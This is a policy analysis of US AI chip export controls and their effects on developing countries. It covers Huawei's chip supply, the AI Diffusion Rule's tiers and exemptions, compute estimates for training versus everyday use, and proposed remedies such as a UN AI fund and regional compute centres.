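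Price is a large part of the appeal. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, found that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charged 20 to 40% less than American ones. Lu and Winter-Levy attribute this to state support and to price wars among Chinese firms whose products differ little. Language coverage adds to the appeal. Alibaba advertised its Qwen3 models as supporting 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, while Meta's comparable Llama 4 covered 12. Lu and Winter-Levy couldn't tell whether the Chinese models were that much better or their makers just made bolder claims.

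Chinese companies have been building the underlying digital infrastructure for longer. Since 2015 the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's Belt and Road programme, has covered 5G networks, undersea cables, data centres and smart cities. Huawei helped build Indonesia's telecoms networks and equipped the national data centre that Senegal built with a Chinese loan and opened in 2021. Lu and Winter-Levy note that Chinese state banks lend to borrowers whom Western lenders avoid and set few explicit conditions, though the banks may expect support on foreign policy. Cheap finance addresses one real cause of the compute gap. But most of this money has gone into ordinary networks and servers, and Chinese lenders have become more cautious as borrowers' debts have grown.

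### Can Huawei supply the chips?

A country that can't get Nvidia processors needs another supplier, most likely Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chips. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most of them for China. Lu and Winter-Levy reached a similar conclusion a month later. American controls on chipmaking equipment kept Chinese output low, and China could not meet its own demand, let alone export.

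Huawei's ambitions have grown since then. In June 2026, the head of its Latin American cloud business said it was considering Ascend chips for the region (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). By September it was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026). But its products still trail Nvidia's best, and its next chip, the Ascend 960, doesn't go on sale until 2027.

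Malaysia is the most advanced case. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported on 7 September that the government was seriously evaluating Huawei's Ascend 910C for a sovereign AI project worth RM2 billion (about US$494 million). State-linked Telekom Malaysia runs the project, which is supposed to keep sensitive government data in the country. If Malaysia went ahead, it would be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI processors over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, adds that the government had not announced a supplier and the number of chips was unclear.

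By a rough calculation, Malaysia's entire budget would buy about 12,000 chips at $40,000 per installed chip, the price in the laboratory example above. That is 6% of Kessler's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, so Huawei could fill the order, and probably several like it. But providing 20 countries with what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each of them, about 50,000 H100s, would take the equivalent of a million H100s, at least five times Kessler's figure for the whole year. Huawei's output has probably risen since, and its production outlook is improving, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. For now, Huawei can equip a few prestigious government projects but can't replace Nvidia across a region.

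American law is an obstacle here too. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The warning rests on General Prohibition 10. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that this provision bars people from dealing in a controlled item if they know, or have reason to know, of a violation involving it. A Malaysian agency could therefore need Washington's permission to buy from Nvidia and risk penalties if it bought from Huawei instead. This supports the political argument about dependence better than anything in the Chinese speeches does.

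### One dependence for another?

Many American analysts reply that a country that turns to China only replaces dependence on the United States with dependence on China. Lu and Winter-Levy expect Chinese infrastructure to be hard to replace once installed, particularly if it comes with Chinese standards. They also point out that censorship and bias can persist in a downloaded model.

China's own export controls are the best evidence for the charge. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electric motors and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them and magnets containing them. The requirement applied to exports to every country, and Indian carmakers ran short of magnets within months.

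In October 2025 Beijing went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if their makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. It said it would review applications case by case where the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. This closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing cited national security, a justification that Xi later urged other countries not to stretch. A truce with Washington suspended the October measures until November 2026 but left the April licences in place. So China, like the United States, has extended its law to goods made in other countries and then used the restriction to bargain.

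One reply from defenders of the Chinese offer is that Beijing can't take back an open-weight model that a Kenyan university has already downloaded. This is an advantage over cloud access, although it doesn't extend to later versions of the model or to the chips that run it.

The other reply is that a second supplier gives a buyer bargaining power, even if neither supplier is benevolent. When Huawei bid to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government, for example, the Trump administration began working on a rival bid, according to Сизов. Egypt may now get a better deal than it would have got from a single bidder. In a related argument, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says Washington's policy has become so erratic that American allies and other middle powers should spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded countries, so that no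 single actor controls every layer.

However, using several suppliers also creates difficulties. Software written for Nvidia's chips must be adapted to run on Huawei's, and a country that combines American cloud services with Chinese hardware may face conflicting rules from both governments. Large buyers such as Egypt and Malaysia can manage these difficulties, but Laos probably can't, and it gains no bargaining power if only one supplier makes it an offer.

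### American, Indian and Gulf alternatives

Washington's answer is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump established by executive order in July 2025. According to Fudan University, groups of American-led companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department issued its call for proposals in March 2026 and opened a 90-day submission window on 1 April. A "pre-set" consortium offers all the layers as a standing package, while an "on-demand" consortium forms around a particular deal and supplies only what that deal needs. The Secretary of Commerce selects the winners after consulting other departments. Buyers get a simpler purchase and possibly cheaper finance, but they take more of their technology from one country. Lu and Winter-Levy, who recommended a programme of this kind, openly said that one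 attraction for Washington is that American-run cloud computing can be "limited or restricted as needed". A programme with that feature would address the complaint that countries lack access to AI technology, but it would also support the complaint that they depend on the United States for it.

Buyers may soon have more than two suppliers. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, an October analysis for CSIS, Dhanani (2026) finds that India and the Gulf states are expanding their technology offerings alongside China, which gives developing countries new choices and creates new challenges for American leadership. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, promised US$1 billion in November 2025 for AI projects in Africa.

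These suppliers add to competition in services and finance more than in hardware. The large Gulf data centres run on American processors that Washington licensed. According to Fudan University, the Emirates accepted conditions that included removing Huawei equipment. An African ministry can rent compute from Abu Dhabi, but BIS still has a say over the next shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi.

### Does China's sponsorship weaken the critique?

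China's motives are a good reason to check its claims, but they don't make the claims false. BIS gave no specific reason in its rule for listing Brazil, and Brazilian journalists made that complaint without help from Beijing. But the suggestion that foreign technical barriers mainly keep developing countries out of AI is wrong for most of Africa, where money, electricity and demand matter far more than export licences.

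China's sponsorship matters more when the claim is about what developing countries think, because part of the evidence is votes, signatures and conference attendance, which China solicits while offering training places and loans. A government may join WAICO to get a training centre without having any view on chip export controls. Criticism made independently of China is therefore stronger evidence, and there is plenty of it. Indian complaints about technology denial predate China's campaign by decades, and India has stayed out of WAICO.

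China's rare-earth controls make it a less credible critic, but they don't refute the principle that one country shouldn't license trade between two others. If that principle is right, Beijing's October 2025 rule was wrong for the same reason as Washington's chip rule. The Trump administration protested loudly against the Chinese rule while relying on a similar one of its own, so neither government applies the principle to itself. A critic in Brasília or Kuala Lumpur can apply it to both, and would be more convincing if they did.

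The critique probably loses some support because China leads it. India's 2024 vote against the Chinese paragraph on export restrictions may be one example. Governments negotiating with Washington for chips also have reason not to co-sponsor a Chinese text, whatever they think of it.

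## Do the critics distinguish training frontier models from everyday use of AI?

A few critics distinguish training frontier models from everyday use, but most write as if a country either has access to AI or lacks it. A clinic can use a chatbot without owning any AI chips, while a company that wants to train a rival chatbot needs tens of thousands. American chip controls barely affect such clinics in most developing countries. This difference weakens the critique, but less than it may seem, because everyday use is starting to need a lot of compute and some of the poorest countries face limits on much more than frontier training.

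### Five kinds of access

1. **Using a chatbot or paid interface.** The developer's chips do the work, wherever they are, and the user needs only a phone or computer and an internet connection. Programmers can connect their own software to the same model through an application programming interface (API).
2. **Running an open-weight model.** The user downloads the model and runs it on hardware they own or rent. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to about 4 gigabytes, runs on a decent laptop. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, slightly too many for the memory of a server with eight H100s.
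3. **Adapting a model to a local language.** A university takes an open-weight model and continues its training on, say, Swahili text.
4. **Training a mid-sized model from scratch.** The example below has 8 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one.
5. **Training a frontier model.** A round figure is 10²⁶ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the parameters of closed models above that level, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub explains.

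A common rule of thumb for the compute that training takes is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. Adapting an 8-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens of Swahili therefore takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly four hours on one server of eight H100s. Training the same model from scratch takes 7.2 × 10²³, which is 15,000 times as many. A frontier run takes about 140 times as many again.

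### From TPP to chips and weeks

The first step is to divide each limit by the H100's TPP of about 15,800, which follows from the chip speed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. (Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for a special type of calculation. Using it would wrongly halve the number of chips.)

The second step converts chips into training time:

seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 0.4 × 990 × 10¹²)

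This assumes, as in the earlier DeepSeek-V3 estimate, that an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to train the 8-billion-parameter model | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access for D:5 customers (November 2026 rule) | 12 million | 760 | 4 weeks | 10.5 years |
| Small orders, per buyer per year (AI Diffusion Rule) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 12 days | 4.7 years |
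| National cap for 2025 to 2027 (AI Diffusion Rule) | 790 million | 50,000 | Under a day | 2 months |
| One approved company in one second-tier country, 2027 (AI Diffusion Rule) | 5,064 million | 320,000 | Under a day | 9 days |

These times are probably too short. Meta reported using 1.3 million H100-hours to train Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model of about this size trained on about this much text, while the formula gives only half a million. At Meta's pace, 760 chips would need ten weeks instead of four, though developers who train with 8-bit numbers can go up to twice as fast. With either correction, 760 chips are still plenty for a mid-sized model but far too few for a frontier one.

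The 12 million TPP threshold counts only compute for customers from D:5 countries or Macau, though it is easy to misread as a limit on data centres in developing countries. A data centre in Nairobi can rent 5,000 H100s to Kenyan hospitals, banks and universities without any of that compute counting towards the threshold.

### Which controls restrict which kind of access?

The position in December 2026 depends on the country. The table leaves out special cases such as local subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

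| Kind of access | Kenya, India and most others | Brazil, Malaysia | D:5 countries such as Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot or paid interface | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Chip controls don't prevent it, but sanctions or company policy may |
| Running an open-weight model | Unrestricted | Licence to buy AI chips, none to rent them | Free on ordinary computers; BIS refuses AI chips by default; renting possible below the threshold |
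| Adapting a model | Unrestricted | Same | Same |
| Training a mid-sized model | Unrestricted | Same | Only on rented chips, below the threshold |
| Training a frontier model | No licence needed | Same | Blocked in practice |

The controls don't cover chatbot use because users never receive the software. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS has long held that no export takes place when a company lets foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as they can't download it. The November rule limits large rentals of chips, but a Congolese company that asks a chatbot to draft its letters uses a tiny fraction of one chip.

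Morrison Foerster notes that BIS did not require a licence to export the parameters of open-weight models even under the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the November rule removed the control on closed models.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to separating frontier training from other uses of AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule that people would keep access to the most advanced models through applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". The rule limited chip rental only for frontier training. A company from a first-tier country that bought chips under the exemption for allies had to certify that it would not rent a company from outside the first tier enough chips to train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An Indian start-up could have rented chips for any other purpose without causing their owner to break that commitment.

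### The exemption for small orders

Critics rarely mention that the AI Diffusion Rule also exempted small orders. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The national laboratory in the earlier example wanted 64. These purchases didn't count towards the national cap, which 30 buyers using their full allowances would have exceeded in a year. BIS set the limit "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

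To use the exemption, the seller had to ship directly to the chips' eventual owner, who had to certify that it had not exceeded its annual allowance. BIS also required notice of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Companies from D:5 countries could not use the exemption, and neither could anyone who bought through a distributor. Excluding distributor sales may have been a serious drawback in smaller markets, where manufacturers often have no sales office and universities buy their servers from local resellers. Those buyers would have needed a licence, and their chips would have counted towards the cap.

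For larger projects, a company from a second-tier country could apply for approved status, which would have let it install about 40,000 H100s in any one country at the start of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, also outside the national cap. BIS set these limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The application process was demanding, and since BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows how many Indian or Brazilian companies would have qualified.

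In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS distinguished in detail between training frontier models and everyday use, a distinction many of the rule's critics ignored. The November 2026 rule draws it less well for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it sets no size threshold for them and deleted the exemption for small orders. A Brazilian university that wants one server of eight H100s to adapt a model to Guarani now needs an American licence, which the AI Diffusion Rule would not have required if the university bought directly. Brazil does benefit from no longer facing a fixed national cap, but a cap of 50,000 chips would have restricted only very large projects, whereas the new licence requirement applies to even the smallest.

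### How much compute the frontier takes

BIS said the national cap would let second-tier countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Whether the cap would have kept them short of the frontier depends on how much compute a frontier model needs, and the American developer Anthropic has published some evidence. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, and that many of the models took considerably less.

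Fifty thousand H100s can carry out 10²⁶ operations in about two months, so the old national cap would have been enough to train most 2026 Claude models. Most of those models would also have fallen below the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling closed models. BIS, however, had expected that an approved company's allowance in late 2026, equivalent to about 270,000 H100s, would be a generation behind.

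Anthropic's figures suggest that know-how would have been a bigger obstacle than the cap for a country with the money for 50,000 chips. But they don't show that Nigeria could have trained a Claude model by buying its full allowance. The 10²⁶ operations don't include the experiments and failed attempts before a successful run, and Anthropic keeps its methods secret. The cap also covered all licensed purchases in a country, so reserving every chip for one model would have left none for anyone else. Some models also need more operations. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, which would take 50,000 H100s about six months.

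They also blur the boundary between adapting a model and training one. A model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and its developer rewards it for doing well. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Most of that gain evidently came from the later stage. A laboratory in Bengaluru or São Paulo could apply similar methods to a good open-weight model without paying for the first stage. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute, because the model has to attempt each task many times, so this adaptation would take far more than four hours on one server.

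Defenders of the controls face a different problem if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. A fixed number of chips will then support more capable AI each year. A threshold that BIS chose to separate everyday AI from the frontier will either fail to stop frontier training or have to be lowered until it restricts ordinary users.

Ordinary hardware is also reaching the thresholds. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's 2022 graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 that BIS uses to define an advanced chip. To avoid restricting gamers too heavily, BIS made exceptions for chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Sellers could send these to D:1 and D:4 countries without a licence. For D:5 countries, they first had to notify BIS, which considered whether the buyer had military ties.

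### How eight critical texts treat the distinction

The eight official statements, UN resolutions, essays and analyses below object to technology restrictions or have been used to support such objections. They can't represent the whole debate, but they show the main positions.

| Text | Type | Distinction | How it treats the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cairo Review | Essay | Draws it | Separates small models for daily use from frontier models, and chips from models and APIs |
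| CSIS, *An Open Door* | Think-tank paper | Draws it | Separates adapting a model from building one |
| Kumar in Völkerrechtsblog | Legal essay | Blurs it | Moves from training to running models to national development |
| Shekhar | Policy essay | Blurs it | Treats limits on chips and model parameters as a loss of AI infrastructure for most of humanity |
| Resolution 78/311 (2024) | UN General Assembly | Blurs it | Asks for fair conditions across the whole life cycle of AI systems |
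| Peaceful-uses resolution (2024) | UN General Assembly | Blurs it | Separates peaceful from military purposes, which is a different line |
| TRENDS Research & Advisory, *The Compute Hierarchy* | Think-tank paper | Rejects it | Holds that inequality depends on who produces AI, whoever uses it |
| Chinese foreign ministry (October 2026) | Official statement | Rejects it | Claims a right to the capabilities for "independent AI development" |

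The Cairo Review draws the distinction most clearly. It expects smaller models to be good enough for many everyday purposes, such as recipes, advice and coding, and it analyses chips, models and online access as three separate chokepoints. But it wrongly claims that under the AI Diffusion Rule, nobody could make frontier models such as GPT-4 or Claude available to users in certain countries without authorisation. The rule controlled exports of the file containing a model's parameters, which chatbot users never receive, and BIS expressly did not restrict their access. GPT-4 was also a poor example, because outside estimates put its training at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the rule's threshold.

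In his essay for Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar lists different kinds of access but treats losing them as a single loss. He writes that without powerful chips, a country can't train competitive models, build the infrastructure to run them at scale or take part in the frontier of a technology that is changing medicine, agriculture, finance and public administration. A ministry of agriculture can use AI to identify crop diseases without training a competitive model, and under the tiers he criticises, an exemption he doesn't mention would have let it buy more than enough chips for that. Sellers needed a licence from the first chip unless an exception applied, and a country could reach the total of 50,000 H100s only through licensed purchases, but Kumar describes that total as the point at which licences became necessary.

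Shekhar accuses Washington of restricting nearly three-quarters of the world's population from "accessing critical U.S. AI infrastructure". This is fair if infrastructure means large numbers of chips and the parameters of the best closed models. But many readers will take it to mean that most people in the world would have lost access to American AI, and the rule didn't stop anyone from using American chatbots. His main worry, that the tiers would damage cooperation on AI safety, doesn't depend on this exaggeration.

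The two UN resolutions are vague for a different reason. Diplomats wrote them to attract votes, and a phrase that covers every stage of an AI system, from design to use, lets each government read its own concern into it. The peaceful-uses resolution divides permitted from forbidden uses by purpose. This doesn't separate training from everyday use, since a developer can train a frontier model for peaceful reasons and an army can use a chatbot.

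The last two texts acknowledge the distinction but treat it as irrelevant. They argue that people who only use AI remain dependent on those who make it, however good the service is. This position is coherent, and even very high chatbot use in Kenya would not refute it. But its supporters need to say how much independence is enough. If a country needs its own frontier model to be independent, then Japan and Italy arguably aren't independent either, though both were in the first tier. If being able to adapt and run open-weight models is enough, most developing countries can do that today without an American licence.

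### Does the distinction answer the critique?

Defenders of the controls can make a strong case that the distinction matters. A nurse who asks a chatbot about drug interactions, a teacher who uses one to prepare lessons and a start-up that builds a product on an API all rely on chips in someone else's data centre, as do most companies in rich countries. Small open-weight models run on ordinary computers, and adapting one to a local language takes a few hours on rented hardware. The hopes expressed in UN resolutions and by development agencies centre on health, education and farming, and these uses mostly need only the first three kinds of access. Kenya, Nigeria, India and Peru don't need a licence even for the other two.

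Critics who say that chip controls deny African farmers the benefits of AI therefore have to identify a benefit that farmers can't get through any of these routes, and show that the controls are the reason. In most African countries, they would find that the reason is a lack of electricity, data or money.

That reply has three weaknesses: everyday use may soon need far more chips, a provider can cut off a country that only rents access, and embargoed countries lose more than the ability to train frontier models.

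#### Agents need far more compute than chatbots

Everyday use of AI used to mean typing questions to a chatbot, but it increasingly means using AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by reading files, using other software and checking their own work. An agent can process hundreds of thousands of tokens where a chatbot would process a few thousand.

Suppose a country wants to run DeepSeek-V3 on its own H100s for a million office workers. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, at about two operations each, so a token takes 74 billion operations. Assume that the chips achieve only 10% of their peak speed, because answering users one token at a time is less efficient than training, and that demand is even throughout the day. Then

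chips = tokens per day × 74 × 10⁹ ÷ (0.1 × 990 × 10¹² × 86,400)

If a million workers each use a chatbot that processes 10,000 tokens a day, the country needs about 90 H100s. If each worker has an agent that processes a million tokens a day, it needs about 8,700. Agents for ten million workers, roughly a tenth of Brazil's workforce, would need about 87,000 chips, well above the old national cap for all uses combined. None of these chips would be used for training. The token counts are invented, and better models and newer chips would reduce the totals, but a hundredfold increase in tokens requires a hundredfold increase in compute.

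Figures on who uses the world's compute also suggest that frontier training is only part of the demand. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million. Some of the rest belonged to the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, but a lot of it evidently served other purposes. A national cap of 50,000 H100s would have been about 0.3% of the world total, and it would have been the same for India as for Lesotho. BIS based its limits on the number of chips needed to train a leading model, but it should also have considered how many a country of 1.4 billion people needs in order to use one.

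The example supports the critics' claim that chip limits affect ordinary users, but not their claim that countries must own the chips, because a Brazilian bank could rent the capacity from an American company that needs no licence. The claim about ownership depends on their separate arguments about cost and control.

#### A provider can withdraw access

The controls restrict chatbot and API access the least, but this access is also the easiest to take away. The Cairo Review calls API restrictions "hidden chokepoints" because a company can impose them without the government announcing a policy. It also observes that companies tend to restrict more than export rules require, as a precaution.

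Something similar has happened with ordinary software. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from its email and office programs after the European Union sanctioned the company, which is partly Russian-owned. India had imposed no sanctions, and American law did not require the cut-off. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A business that relied on AI agents for its accounts and customer service would presumably struggle to go even a few days without them.

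This objection applies to all rented access, including cloud chips, but not to an open-weight model on a computer that the user owns. A government worried about a cut-off has good reason to keep such a model running for essential services, and running a small one takes little or no controlled hardware. It has much less reason to train its own frontier model. The risk of withdrawal therefore supports wider access to chips for running and adapting models, which is less than critics who write about "the frontier" usually demand.

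#### Embargoed countries lose more than frontier training

The distinction between training frontier models and everyday use helps poor D:5 countries least. BIS explained in the AI Diffusion Rule that its earlier controls had a different purpose from the national caps. It had restricted single servers as well as large clusters because it decided that armies and intelligence services in countries of concern could benefit from "even small quantities" of advanced chips. That reasoning makes sense for China or Russia, but much less for Haiti or the Central African Republic, which are also in D:5.

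A university in Kinshasa that wanted eight H100s to adapt a model to Lingala would be far from training a frontier model, but BIS would still presume that it should deny the export license. The exemption for small orders would not have helped, because it excluded D:5 countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The university could use small models on ordinary computers, perhaps with gaming cards if the seller notified BIS. It could also rent chips abroad, but that would require a fast connection, payment in foreign currency and sending its data to another country.

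Even renting may be less certain than the threshold of 760 H100s suggests. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as a total for the compute that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides to "companies" from D:5 countries or Macau. If that means all such customers together, a data centre in Johor that already rents 750 H100s to Chinese companies would need a licence before renting 64 to the Congolese university, and it might well turn the university away to avoid applying for one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to compute for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer. BIS could settle the question when it responds to comments on the rule. For a small customer from a poor country, the answer matters more than the size of the threshold.

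## What remedies do the critics propose?

Some critics want the US government to change its rules, which would cost little, but the government has shown little interest. Others propose funds, shared computing centres and public chip pools. These could start without American consent, but they would need a lot of money, and nearly all the chips would still be American.

### Changing the controls

In his essay for Völkerrechtsblog, Shivam Kumar argues that a state that controls access to chips should, at a minimum, publish the principles by which it sorts countries, let those countries help set the criteria, and give them a procedure for review. For Brazil, this would mean that BIS states what evidence of diversion puts a country on the November list, what would take it off, and when BIS will review the listing.

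A company on the Entity List can already ask a committee of US agencies to remove it, and an exporter can appeal a licence refusal within the Commerce Department. But the appeal procedure doesn't cover regulations, so Brazil can't use it to challenge its listing. BIS probably wouldn't need a new law to create a removal procedure for countries.

This remedy would take some staff time and reduce secrecy. Smugglers could learn from published criteria which signs BIS looks for, and BIS can't always reveal evidence that comes from intelligence. The bigger weakness is political, because the pressure in Washington to review BIS's decisions comes largely from people who think it approves too many exports. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Kumar says would ban the export of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for two years and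 require Congress to approve individual licences.

An exemption for small orders would probably help universities and hospitals soonest, but Kumar doesn't ask for one. BIS wrote such an exemption into the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted it in November. BIS could restore it for the five listed countries and extend it to purchases through local resellers. The risk is that smugglers would split their orders among front companies.

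An exemption for public-interest buyers could be much tighter than the old one. If accredited universities, public hospitals and national laboratories could each buy 64 chips a year, smugglers would need nearly 800 institutions that passed as genuine to collect 50,000 chips annually, compared with about 30 front companies under the old exemption. BIS would have to check each buyer, which is hardest in countries like Somalia, where buyers most need the exemption.

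### International oversight

For a more ambitious remedy, Kumar points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure nobody diverts material to weapons. He offers it as a proof of concept, not a template. He doesn't say how a chip agency would work, but by analogy governments would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there and find out who was using them. Countries that passed could buy chips without a separate American licence for each sale.

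Inspecting data centres would address diversion better than a list of countries does, because it would produce evidence about particular buildings. A chip agency might cost less than the IAEA, whose regular budget is more than €400 million a year, since large data centres are few and hard to hide. But checking what customers do with the chips would be difficult and intrusive.

Kumar points out that the IAEA's own structure reproduces the hierarchy it is supposed to manage. Nuclear-armed states sit permanently on its board, while other states submit to inspections that don't apply equally to existing arsenals. A chip agency built the same way would inspect data centres in Malaysia but not those in Virginia, although most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. India objected to that kind of arrangement for decades. The United States would also have to give up sole control over licences,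 and Kumar considers the political will for binding oversight "close to absent".

Widening the Wassenaar Arrangement would be easier than creating a new body, but it would give developing countries less than they might hope. Its members agree on which goods to control, and each decides its own licence applications. India, Mexico and South Africa are among the 42 members, but the five countries on the November list are not. The United States has also been bypassing the arrangement by working with a few allies.

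Talks on AI safety may give developing countries another chance to negotiate access to chips. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposal concerned dangerous AI systems, not who may buy chips. Developing countries could still try to link the two issues by offering to accept inspections in return for access.

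### A UN fund for AI capacity

A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres's report to the UN General Assembly, proposes starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions from governments and foundations, possibly with money from companies and development banks. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and a steering committee that included donors, UN agencies and recipients' representatives would guide decisions.

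The fund would first help a group of countries with almost no AI capacity acquire basic compute, data, trained staff and a national strategy over two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy.

If the fund raised $3 billion and divided it equally among 50 countries, each would get $60 million, enough for 1,500 chips at the $40,000 per installed chip assumed in the laboratory example. That would leave nothing for electricity, data or salaries. Those chips would be a useful start for a small country, but they wouldn't change the world distribution of compute.

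Raising the money is the main difficulty. Guterres suggests that technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year this way would take between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions, depending on the rate, and platforms could decline to take part. He also suggests bonds backed by donors' future pledges, which worked for vaccines, and cancelling debts in exchange for spending on AI.

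Progress has been slow. After submitting the report, Guterres told governments that he would soon begin consultations on the fund, according to a speech published by the United Nations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). Some months later he was still promising recommendations "soon", according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then more than 20 countries had, however, nominated training centres for a related UN network. Guterres is stepping down after ten years, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026), so his successor will have to raise most of the money.

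The UN report warns that governments and others have announced several AI funds without clearly identifying who will pay. It also notes that the $60 billion fund proposed in Kigali, even if it covered all of Africa, could leave out 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere.

Funding alone wouldn't exempt countries from licence requirements either. Nine of the least developed countries, including Haiti, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are on the D:5 list. For countries at the earliest stage, the UN report recommends a small amount of local compute supplemented by cloud services. This avoids most of the licensing problem but leaves them renting compute from foreign companies.

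### Shared regional centres

Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of compute through shared regional pools of graphics processors. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Arab News' *How developing countries can make the most of AI* argues for pooling on the grounds that no developing country can afford the necessary investment alone. It cites CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. CSIS suggests using regional facilities more narrowly, to adapt open models to local needs.

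At the laboratory example's prices, owning 1,000 H100s for four years costs about $60 million. If the 15 members of the Caribbean Community split that equally, each would pay $1 million a year. They could put a shared centre wherever electricity is most reliable, and it would be easier to keep busy than 15 small clusters.

A regional centre could also help embargoed countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan are all in group D:5 and belong to the East African Community. BIS would presumably refuse to license a cluster in any of them. A centre in Nairobi, however, could buy chips without a general licence requirement and rent them to customers from all three countries, as long as those customers' combined use stayed below about 760 H100s. Other American sanctions might still exclude particular customers.

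The hard part of a regional AI centre is deciding who gets to use the machines. Physicists at CERN work on shared experiments, but a regional centre would serve companies that compete and ministries that don't want their data in a neighbour's jurisdiction. The host government could also cut off the other countries, which is the problem critics want to escape.

Africa's best-known project is commercial. In 2025, Cassava Technologies said it planned to install about 12,000 Nvidia processors over three to four years in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The first 3,000 or so were due in South Africa by the middle of that year. Confirmed figures for processors in service are harder to find. The project is African-owned and puts computing closer to African users, but Cassava rents out the capacity, and there is no guarantee that universities can afford it. The Egyptian site also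 needs an American licence because US export rules place Egypt in country group D:4.

### India's public chip pool

India has tried the most developed public remedy. In March 2024 its cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion (about US$1.25 billion at the time) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which offers subsidised compute to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Companies bid to supply the chips at the lowest hourly price, and the government pays part of the user's bill instead of buying the chips itself.

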